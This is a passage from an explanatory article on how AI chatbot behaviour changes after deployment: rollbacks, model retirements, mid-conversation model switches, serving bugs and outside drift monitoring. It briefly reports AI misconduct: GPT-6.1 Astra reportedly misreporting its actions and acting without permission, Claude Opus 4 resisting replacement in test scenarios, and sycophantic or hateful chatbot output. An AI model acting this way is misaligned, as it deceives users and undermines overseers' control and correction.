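The rollback concerned ChatGPT, but OpenAI also sold GPT-4o through its API under several names. The alias gpt-4o was not affected because it still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality* had confirmed this link shortly before the episode. Developers who had pinned that snapshot or the November one also kept the same model.

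VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement* describes a study that compared how readily different models validated users. Cheng, one of the researchers, said that they had tested GPT-4o through the API, which gave them a version from late 2024. Their GPT-4o results therefore came from an older version than the one that caused the backlash and, if the Times is right, than the one that replaced it.

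Another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered it since August 2024 and charged more for it than for the regular GPT-4o. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, warned in March that building on it was risky because it tended to change without notice. When OpenAI moved the alias to the March 27 version, it announced the change in the ChatGPT release notes but not in the API changelog, where developers would look.

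What happened to this alias in late April is less certain. On April 26 The Decoder wrote that it still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. If so, developers who used it got the sycophantic update and then the rollback, as ChatGPT users did. But OpenAI's entries for April 25 and April 29 do not mention the API, and the company's *Changelog* records neither change.

At least three checkpoints were therefore in use as GPT-4o on April 26, 2025: the August and November snapshots in the API and the new model in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave none of ChatGPT's 2025 versions of GPT-4o a dated API name that developers could keep using. It had planned to release one for the March version within weeks, but the changelog lists no such release. When OpenAI later announced that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest, a developer asked in the forum thread *Deprecation of chat-gpt-4o-latest* whether the same model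 was available under another name. Another developer could suggest only similar models, the closest being the November 2024 snapshot.

### The o4-mini rollback

OpenAI reversed another update five weeks after its account of the GPT-4o episode. On June 6, 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of its small reasoning model o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers. OpenAI's automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags", which generally mark material that a filter finds may break the rules.

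OpenAI's own monitoring found the fault in June, and there was no public outcry comparable to the one in April, when complaints had played a large part in alerting the company. The one-sentence entry does not give the size of the increase, the kind of content involved or how long the rollback would take. During the rollback, o4-mini users may have been divided between two checkpoints, as GPT-4o users had been.

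The *Model Release Notes* contain no entry for the original deployment of the o4-mini update, so someone who relied on them would have learned of the update only when OpenAI announced that it was rolling it back.

The notes list no further rollback of this kind up to August 2026. The nearest case involved the setting for how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened that time, intending to change only the Light and Standard settings, but accidentally reduced Extended as well. It restored Extended on February 4.

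### OpenAI's promise to announce updates

OpenAI admitted on May 2, 2025, that it had communicated badly about the April update. It had not announced the change proactively because it expected it to be subtle, and its release notes had contained too little information. Altman had posted about the update and the notes had an entry for it, so it was not entirely silent, but the entry presented the new conversational style as an improvement and did not mention the new reward signal. The prompt patch of April 27 had no entry.

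OpenAI promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each one.

OpenAI does not appear to have kept the promise with its o4-mini deployment, which came within about a month. In other cases it did announce small changes. On May 12, 2025, it reported a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that made the model more likely to call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In October it described an update that trained GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress.

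On January 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, meant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The entry's heading called it a system prompt update, so readers could tell it was not about a newly trained model. This was an improvement on the April 2025 notes, which left out the prompt patch.

OpenAI shortened the thinking times on January 10 but did not list the change in the notes until February 4. For those 25 days, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label. A user who notices worse answers cannot tell whether the model or the thinking time has changed, although the promise arguably covered only model updates, not product settings such as thinking time.

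OpenAI announced updates to its Instant models on February 10, March 3, March 16 and May 28, 2026. Some of the announcements were specific. On March 16, for example, OpenAI said it was reducing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which the model had been using to tease further answers.

Two other changes are missing from the *Model Release Notes*, though neither was silent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced that model as ChatGPT's new default on May 5, 2026. OpenAI updated the model on June 24, and the API changelog has an entry for the alias that day. Within hours, Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026), a page from a site that tracks changes to apps, listed the improvements, including better use of earlier messages in a conversation.

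It is hard to reconstruct which model was in ChatGPT on a given day, partly because OpenAI spreads its announcements over several places. The *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate page from the *Model Release Notes*, mix new models with product news. In October 2026 they covered both the arrival of GPT-6.1 Terra and a new way to pay for subscriptions in Vietnam. A reader may have to compare both sets of notes with the API changelog and OpenAI's blog.

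OpenAI has done less to keep its promise about limitations. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could slightly reduce audio quality, and that voice mode still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But its entries for the four Instant updates from February to May 2026 describe improvements without a comparable account of the new versions' weaknesses. OpenAI does tell users in the May entry that they are losing canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code.

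### A launch that OpenAI stopped

In May 2025 OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had "regressed in two areas": it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

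OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model had reportedly become less lazy, which would have been a selling point. This is some evidence that the promise had an effect, but OpenAI might have stopped the release under its older rules too, because a model that takes actions on a user's computer can do more direct damage than one that flatters. OpenAI caught the fault before launch, so it had nothing to roll back. GPT-6 Astra stayed in service, and OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2.

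## Withdrawn models brought back, and conversations that change model midway

When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu. Users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Unlike in the April rollback, OpenAI kept the new model in service and ran the old one beside it until February 2026.

### GPT-4o after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, describing it in the release notes as "a single auto-switching system" that combined the best of the company's earlier models. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, however, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) attributes this to the model's people-pleasing style.

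On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement and explained why it had earlier brought the model back (OpenAI, 2026). Some Plus and Pro subscribers had said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI says this feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the answers are. It considered GPT-4o replaceable once those features were in place.

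OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say whether it counted free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If it did, the share among paying subscribers was higher. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after giving subscribers 15 days' notice. It later gave them 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. The day before GPT-4o's retirement, ChatGPT still offered models under at least nine names: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

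OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, which had replaced GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. Some organisations kept GPT-4o longer than GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Enterprise customers kept GPT-5 until February 19, while Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. ChatGPT's voice and image features continued to run on models with a base model similar to GPT-4o's.

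GPT-4o stayed in the API, but its snapshots there date from 2024, so a subscriber who switched to one would have got an older checkpoint than the one they had been using.

### How a conversation moves to another model

Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the language model the transcript so far, and the model writes the next part. The model doesn't store the conversation in its weights, so any checkpoint that can read the transcript can continue the conversation.

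As a model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for each token at many points in the network. The "key" helps the model find earlier passages that matter to what it is writing, and the "value" carries information from them. Servers store these numbers in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a new model cannot use the old model's cache, because keys and values only work with the weights that produced them. The new model has to process the transcript from the beginning, a step called pre-filling.

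Pre-filling also happens when a conversation moves to another server running the same checkpoint, because storing and transferring the cache usually takes too many resources. In that case, the second server recreates the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

ChatGPT can change the model in a conversation for several reasons, even if the user never touches the menu.

GPT-5's router chooses either a faster model or a reasoning model to answer each message, so two consecutive answers can come from different weights. This differs from the routing inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of the model's sub-networks, all of which belong to one checkpoint.

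In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. These users then got the Instant model unless they asked for more reasoning. By March 2026 they could ask for it by selecting "Thinking" from a menu, which gave them GPT-5.4 mini.

In September 2025 OpenAI began routing the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model. On October 3 it announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. From then on, such messages went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or any non-reasoning model. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, so a subscriber who had gone back to it could still receive some answers from GPT-5. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

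**Usage limits.** In May 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users who had reached their limit on GPT-4o. In March 2026, it made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Paying users cannot select GPT-5.4 mini from the menu, so they get it only when ChatGPT switches them to it. In 2025, OpenAI's programming tool Codex instead let users choose whether to switch to a smaller model when they had used 90% of a five-hour allowance.

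When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations moved to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on which version of GPT-5.1 they had used. Old GPT-4o conversations now default to these models too. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, ChatGPT did not yet have GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4, so a user who reopened a GPT-4o conversation in late February presumably got GPT-5.2.

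Business customers have some control over the timing. They can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

### One conversation, turn by turn

The conversation below is invented, but every automatic switch follows a rule OpenAI has published. The user is a Plus subscriber who wants help with a detective story.

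| Turn | Date | What happens | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 20, 2025 | The user selects GPT-4o and asks for a plot | GPT-4o |
| 2 | October 20, 2025 | The user mentions feeling desperate, and the router steps in | GPT-5 Instant |
| 3 | October 20, 2025 | The user returns to the story | GPT-4o |
| 4 | November 24, 2025 | The user selects GPT-5.1 Thinking to check the timeline of the crime | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
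| 5 | March 30, 2026 | The user reopens the conversation after GPT-5.1's retirement | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 6 | March 30, 2026 | The user reaches the limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 mini |

Five models answer in six turns, and the user chose only two of them. After February 13, the user could not have switched back to GPT-4o, even manually.

At turn 6, GPT-5.4 mini continues from five earlier answers by four other models. If GPT-4o put a contradiction into the plot at turn 1, GPT-5.4 mini may repeat it. Someone investigating the error would need to know which model wrote the last answer, but might find the cause in text from a model withdrawn from ChatGPT weeks earlier.

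The user still sees the same conversation in the same place, and a later model can refer to the detective by name. The tone and the quality of the reasoning may change, and so may anything an earlier model had worked out but not written down, such as who committed the crime.

### What the user is talking to

Philosophers disagree about whether the user in this example has been talking to one thing or several. The question matters personally to some users. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying he has received hundreds of emails from people who regard a chatbot as at least a colleague. They often believe that a new entity emerged over weeks or months of conversation, give it a name such as "Aura", and worry about its future.

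Chalmers considers several candidates for what such people are talking to:

- the model, meaning the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define
- the physical instance, meaning particular hardware running the model
- the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware
- the thread, meaning a series of instances that pass a conversation on from one to the next

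Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation, and because the same model behaves very differently with different users. He rejects the physical instance because a conversation may pass through many servers, each of which handles many other conversations. The virtual instance avoids both problems. In his analogy, as *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells it, an online shopping cart is real and usable even though machines around the world maintain it.

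A virtual instance is an instance of one particular model, so it cannot survive a switch to another. Chalmers therefore settles on "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. An instance belongs to the same thread as the previous one if it receives the conversation's history, including the latest message and answer. On this account, all six turns belong to one thread. A new chat with GPT-4o would start another thread, even with the same weights as at turn 1.

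Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the thread, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs and desires. He does not need to assume that it has a mind. He acknowledges that this is a low standard, and a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment meets it.

Congdon argues that GPT-5's router splits a conversation into two threads, one for the Instant model and one for the Thinking model. But under the definition he quotes, the conversation remains one thread because the router passes the history on. His other objection is better. He expects that two models could alternate tokens in a single answer and still produce coherent text, though he has not tried it. Chalmers's definition would seem to count even this as one thread, in which case a thread requires very little beyond a shared transcript.

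Beckmann and Butlin think a shared transcript is not enough. They favour the virtual instance and conclude that a conversation with several models contains several minds in succession, if it contains any. Their argument rests on how much more than text a model carries forward. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

$$8 \text{ heads} \times 80 \text{ layers} \times 100 \text{ earlier tokens} = 64{,}000$$

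separate connections to earlier positions, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. Some of these signals work like intentions. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" became active inside the model before it had written any of the new line, and it steered the line towards that ending.

If another model takes over after the words "His hunger", it receives those words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and Beckmann and Butlin suggest that it might end on "habit" instead. ChatGPT's documented switches come between messages, so they would rarely interrupt a sentence, but they could change the murderer in the detective story in the same way. When the same checkpoint moves to a new server, pre-filling rebuilds the plan.

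By this account the user met at least five interlocutors. It is less clear how to count GPT-4o's return at turn 3, because Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether an instance that a server rebuilds from the transcript is the old one or a new one. They also accept that a person might survive having their mental states suddenly replaced, as could conceivably happen in brain surgery, so the argument against the thread is strong but not conclusive. The argument also assumes that having a belief depends on what is represented inside the system.

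Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, assume instead that a thing has mental states if attributing them to it is the best way to predict what it does. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion because each step is a separate event, connected to the others only by the text. Birch compares this to one doctor taking over from another with only the clinical notes. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of one model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions.

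They admit that this reply does not cover a switch to a different model. For those cases, they argue that the character emerges in the exchange between the user and whichever models take part, rather than being inside any model. Similarly, several men in *The Princess Bride* take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in succession. The character survives if each new model can represent its psychology and act accordingly. They think the successive models may need to be somewhat similar, since not everyone could play the pirate.

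This makes survival depend partly on the models involved, which seems right for GPT-4o. Subscribers who asked for it back said they missed its warmth and style, so for them GPT-5 evidently did not play the part well enough. Many others may not have noticed a difference. On Chalmers's account, by contrast, the thread continues however much the new model differs from the old one.

Under any of these accounts, it is still necessary to record which checkpoint wrote each answer. The developer can't test a thread for sycophancy before release or correct a fault in it by retraining "Aura".

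### What happens to retired weights

OpenAI was able to restore GPT-4o in 2025 because it still had the weights. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, writes that companies almost never delete a model completely when they retire it. Some remove it from their app but keep running it elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It does not guarantee that anyone will be able to use them. Anthropic calls storage low-cost, whereas the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

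Anthropic's stated reasons include the interests of users and researchers, as well as the behaviour of the models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical way to object. Anthropic hopes that a less final form of retirement will make such behaviour less likely. More speculatively, it also cites the possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

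Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and stores the transcript with the weights. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral and included a request for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic published a support page in response, but it does not promise to act on such requests in general.

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of claude.ai can still use it, and developers can apply for access through the API. The "retired" model therefore still answers users alongside models two years newer.

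In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in writing outside conversations with users. Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but do not edit. The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not committed to treating other models the same way. In its documentation, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

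OpenAI did not say in its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement what will happen to the weights once the API snapshots shut down. In the retirement notices described earlier, Google tells developers where their requests will go, but this does not show whether it keeps the old weights. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

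The developer's policy matters less for models whose weights are public, as many of DeepSeek's are. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Google has done the same with its Gemma models.

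## Changed behaviour without a new model: Anthropic's 2025 faults and similar incidents

In August and early September 2025, many Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some suspected Anthropic of quietly changing its models. In September Anthropic published a technical report confirming the decline. It blamed "infrastructure bugs alone", meaning faults in the servers and software that run the models, rather than a change of checkpoint.

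Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic as saying that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran exactly the same software, so the company saw no way for the model's behaviour to drift. In 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimisations, so the software was not exactly the same everywhere, although Anthropic told customers that it held all three to "strict equivalence standards".

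### The three faults

The dates below come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

| Fault | Model | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to August 28 |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
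| Faulty selection of the next token | Haiku 3.5 | August 26 to September 5 |

The first fault, which InfoQ calls a context window routing error, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a provider may set up separate groups of servers for shorter and longer windows. The fault affected only a small percentage of requests at first. It grew from August 29 and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

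If the service had routed each request independently, a developer who sent ten requests in that hour would have had an 83% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.84¹⁰). If it tended to keep each user on the same server, fewer people would have noticed a problem, but those who did would have received many bad answers in a row.

The second fault was an error in token generation, caused by a wrong setting on the Claude API's TPU servers. Users saw odd characters or broken code. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of a status notice, describes what was probably the same event for Opus 4.1. Anthropic had rolled out a new version of its inference stack, the software that runs the model, without changing the weights. Some answers became less intelligent or malformed, so Anthropic rolled the software back.

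The third fault was in the step that selects the next token. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The sampling code narrows these down to the most probable few, which is called top-k, and draws one at random. Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k, which is faster than an exact one. On TPUs, the XLA compiler translates the code into instructions for the chip, and a hidden bug in the compiler mistranslated it.

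Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "Rome" 4%. If the faulty code drops "Paris" from the list, the probability of "Lyon" rises to 60% and that of "Rome" to 40%, so the user gets a wrong answer even though the weights produced sensible probabilities.

It is less clear which models the third fault affected. InfoQ names only Haiku 3.5 and says the fault lasted almost two weeks. Anthropic also lists Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 in its incident log, for what appears to be the same bug.

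All three faults were active between August 26 and August 28. Sonnet 4 had at least two of them at once until September 2, so the same checkpoint gave normal answers to most users and different kinds of bad answers to others.

### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic fixed the routing fault 30 days after it began. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) notes that the faults went undetected for weeks even though they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. But the peak came only four days before the fix. For most of August, the share was much smaller and the fault was harder to see.

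A fault that affects few requests barely changes a model's average score. If a model passes 80% of test tasks and a fault cuts its success rate to 40% on one request in a hundred, the overall score falls to 79.6%, a drop that is easy to mistake for chance. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults at first, and users' complaints initially looked like normal variation. The symptoms also differed between models and platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic said that detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs.

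Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality monitoring, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, objected that Anthropic was relying more on evaluations of the whole model. He saw no sign of unit tests, which automatically check one piece of code at a time. His criticism applies well to the token-selection fault, since an automated test can check whether top-k returns the most probable tokens. It applies less well to the routing fault, because every server can pass its own tests while requests go to the wrong server.

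### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble again on January 12 and 13, 2026. Mismatched settings between servers led its load balancer to send too much Opus 4.5 traffic to some of them, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Users had errors, which are at least easy to notice, and degraded service for about two hours in total.

A longer episode followed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights and the API were unaffected. Anthropic's explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three separate changes.

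On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic notified users within the program and let them choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. It reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.

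The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, where the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude lost more of this record, it became forgetful and repetitive. Users lost roughly what they would lose in a switch to another model, although the same checkpoint answered throughout. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

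The third change shows how an instruction written for a new model can affect older models that share its software. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic released it on April 16 with a new line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Older models received the line too. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

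Suppose three people are using the same Opus 4.6 checkpoint on April 1. The first works in Claude Code without a break and has set the effort to high, so she notices nothing wrong. The second uses the default effort and returns from a long lunch to a session that keeps losing its reasoning. The third uses the API, which neither change affects.

Anthropic again took weeks to work out what was happening. It began investigating in early March, but neither its staff's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the March 26 bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. It will also introduce riskier changes gradually. A gradual rollout exposes fewer people to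 a fault, but users of the same model have different configurations until it is complete.

### Thinking time, speed and image encoders at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI shortened thinking times for GPT-5.2, one of them by accident. These times are settings outside the model's weights. OpenAI made the intentional cuts because it had observed that users preferred faster answers, and on February 3 it slightly shortened the Standard setting again.

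That same day, OpenAI announced that it had sped up GPT-5.2 in the API without changing the weights. It had improved the software that runs the model, whereas answers in ChatGPT arrived sooner because the model reasoned for less time. Users could not have told from the speed alone which change had happened.

OpenAI's statement about the API rules out a new checkpoint but does not fully guarantee identical answers. A faster way of doing the same arithmetic can round numbers differently, which occasionally changes which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) includes such software changes among the possible causes of a shift in a model's output.

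A provider can also apply a customer's settings wrongly. OpenAI's image model gpt-image-1.5 edited pictures at high fidelity even when customers had explicitly asked for low, until OpenAI fixed the error on January 9, 2026.

The image-encoder fixes for GPT-5.4 and for GPT-6 Sol and Luna are harder to classify. OpenAI called the GPT-5.4 bug small but acknowledged that the GPT-6 bug had degraded image understanding. It fixed the GPT-6 bug three days after releasing the models, so anyone who tested them on images before the fix measured worse performance than customers got afterwards.

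OpenAI has not said whether its fixes replaced the image encoder's weights or only corrected the code that prepares pictures for the encoder. An image encoder usually has learned weights of its own, so replacing them would put a new checkpoint behind an old name, whereas correcting the code would change only the serving configuration. The fixes are therefore not clear examples of changed behaviour with unchanged weights.

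### Grok's system prompt on X

The most noticeable changes came from system prompts. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. In February 2025 it briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the names of a streaming service. xAI acknowledged that the person had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that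 the public could comment on changes.

On July 7 an update to other code reactivated old instructions for Grok to reply like a human, match the tone of the post it was answering and not fear offending people. Over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, then removed the old code. The instructions had come through a separate piece of code, so a published system prompt may not contain everything a model receives.

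xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech quotes. An outsider could reasonably have blamed a new model, because Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the incident. The episode also shows how much a prompt can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI had edited a system prompt in April 2025 to make a sycophantic model less harmful, whereas a few restored lines at xAI made Grok more harmful.

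### Why varied behaviour does not prove mixed generations

The probability that a user gets answer $y$ to prompt $x$ depends on the weights, $\theta$, and on everything else in the serving configuration, $c$. During the worst hour of August 31, 2025, the routing fault alone would have given Sonnet 4's users this mixture:

$$0.84\,P(y \mid x;\theta,c_1) + 0.16\,P(y \mid x;\theta,c_2)$$

Here $c_1$ is the normal configuration and $c_2$ the one that misrouted requests met. The weights are the same in both terms. Now suppose that Anthropic had instead been partway through a rollout, with 16% of requests going to a new checkpoint, $\theta'$:

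$$0.84\,P(y \mid x;\theta,c_1) + 0.16\,P(y \mid x;\theta',c_1)$$

If the new checkpoint made the same kinds of mistake, users would see the same pattern of answers in both cases, but only the second case has two generations in service. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs information from the provider, such as a record of which weights each server had loaded.

Even a chatbot that is working properly gives varied answers, because most chatbots choose tokens partly at random and the underlying probabilities also shift a little. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the probabilities of the first token fluctuated around steady averages. One reason is that a server processes several users' requests together, and the other requests in the batch can affect rounding in the calculations. Successive requests may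 also go to different chips. Outside monitors therefore look for a lasting shift instead of a single odd answer.

One reply is that users experience only the behaviour. A programmer whose code breaks is not helped by learning that the weights were unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues take a similar view for monitoring, counting two services as equivalent only if both give the same distribution of answers to every prompt. They do not try to separate the causes of a change, since any systematic difference can break an application or spoil a research result.

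The reply is right about judging reliability or harm, but the cause still determines who is affected and what will help. Pinning a snapshot protects a developer from a change of weights, but it could not have protected Sonnet 4 customers from misrouted requests. A provider can withdraw a bad prompt in hours, but to remove a fault that training has put into the weights, it has to go back to another checkpoint or train a new one.

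*Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* (2026), a user's analysis on the Japanese site Zenn, found no direct evidence that Anthropic had altered the model's weights, but argued that the quality users received could still have fallen. The user had noticed that Opus 4.8 sometimes seemed worse from mid-June 2026, especially in Claude Code, and collected similar complaints. In one of them, a developer had counted 148 unreadable tool calls in about 9,805 turns with Opus 4.8, and none with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. These counts suggest more than an impression, but they come from one person's logs, and the analysis acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether the model or Claude Code's handling of its output was responsible.

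The same analysis describes one way that generations do mix. Claude Code can switch to a fallback model when the chosen one is overloaded, and it reruns requests to Fable 5 on an Opus model if a safety classifier flags them. A sudden change in behaviour mid-session may therefore come from a different checkpoint or from the same one in a different configuration.

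## Outside monitoring of endpoints for unannounced change

Users who suspect a model has changed usually have only their impressions as evidence. A better check is to send an endpoint the same prompts at different times and test whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. Several research groups outside the big providers have developed such tests since 2023, and the cheapest costs less than a dollar a year per endpoint.

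### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could have scored 100% by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the four models did the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that the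 study gave no evidence of lost ability. In their view, fine-tuning can bring out or suppress an ability gained in pre-training.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite; calling all of them composite would score 50%. It had also largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the March version of GPT-4 scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, which means that much of the gap came from how the two versions responded to the instruction.

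The March score of 84% depends on the choice of composites, so it may not show real ability. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, which is enough to show that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it got about 70% of the composites right, which is close to the share it could have recognised from the last digit.

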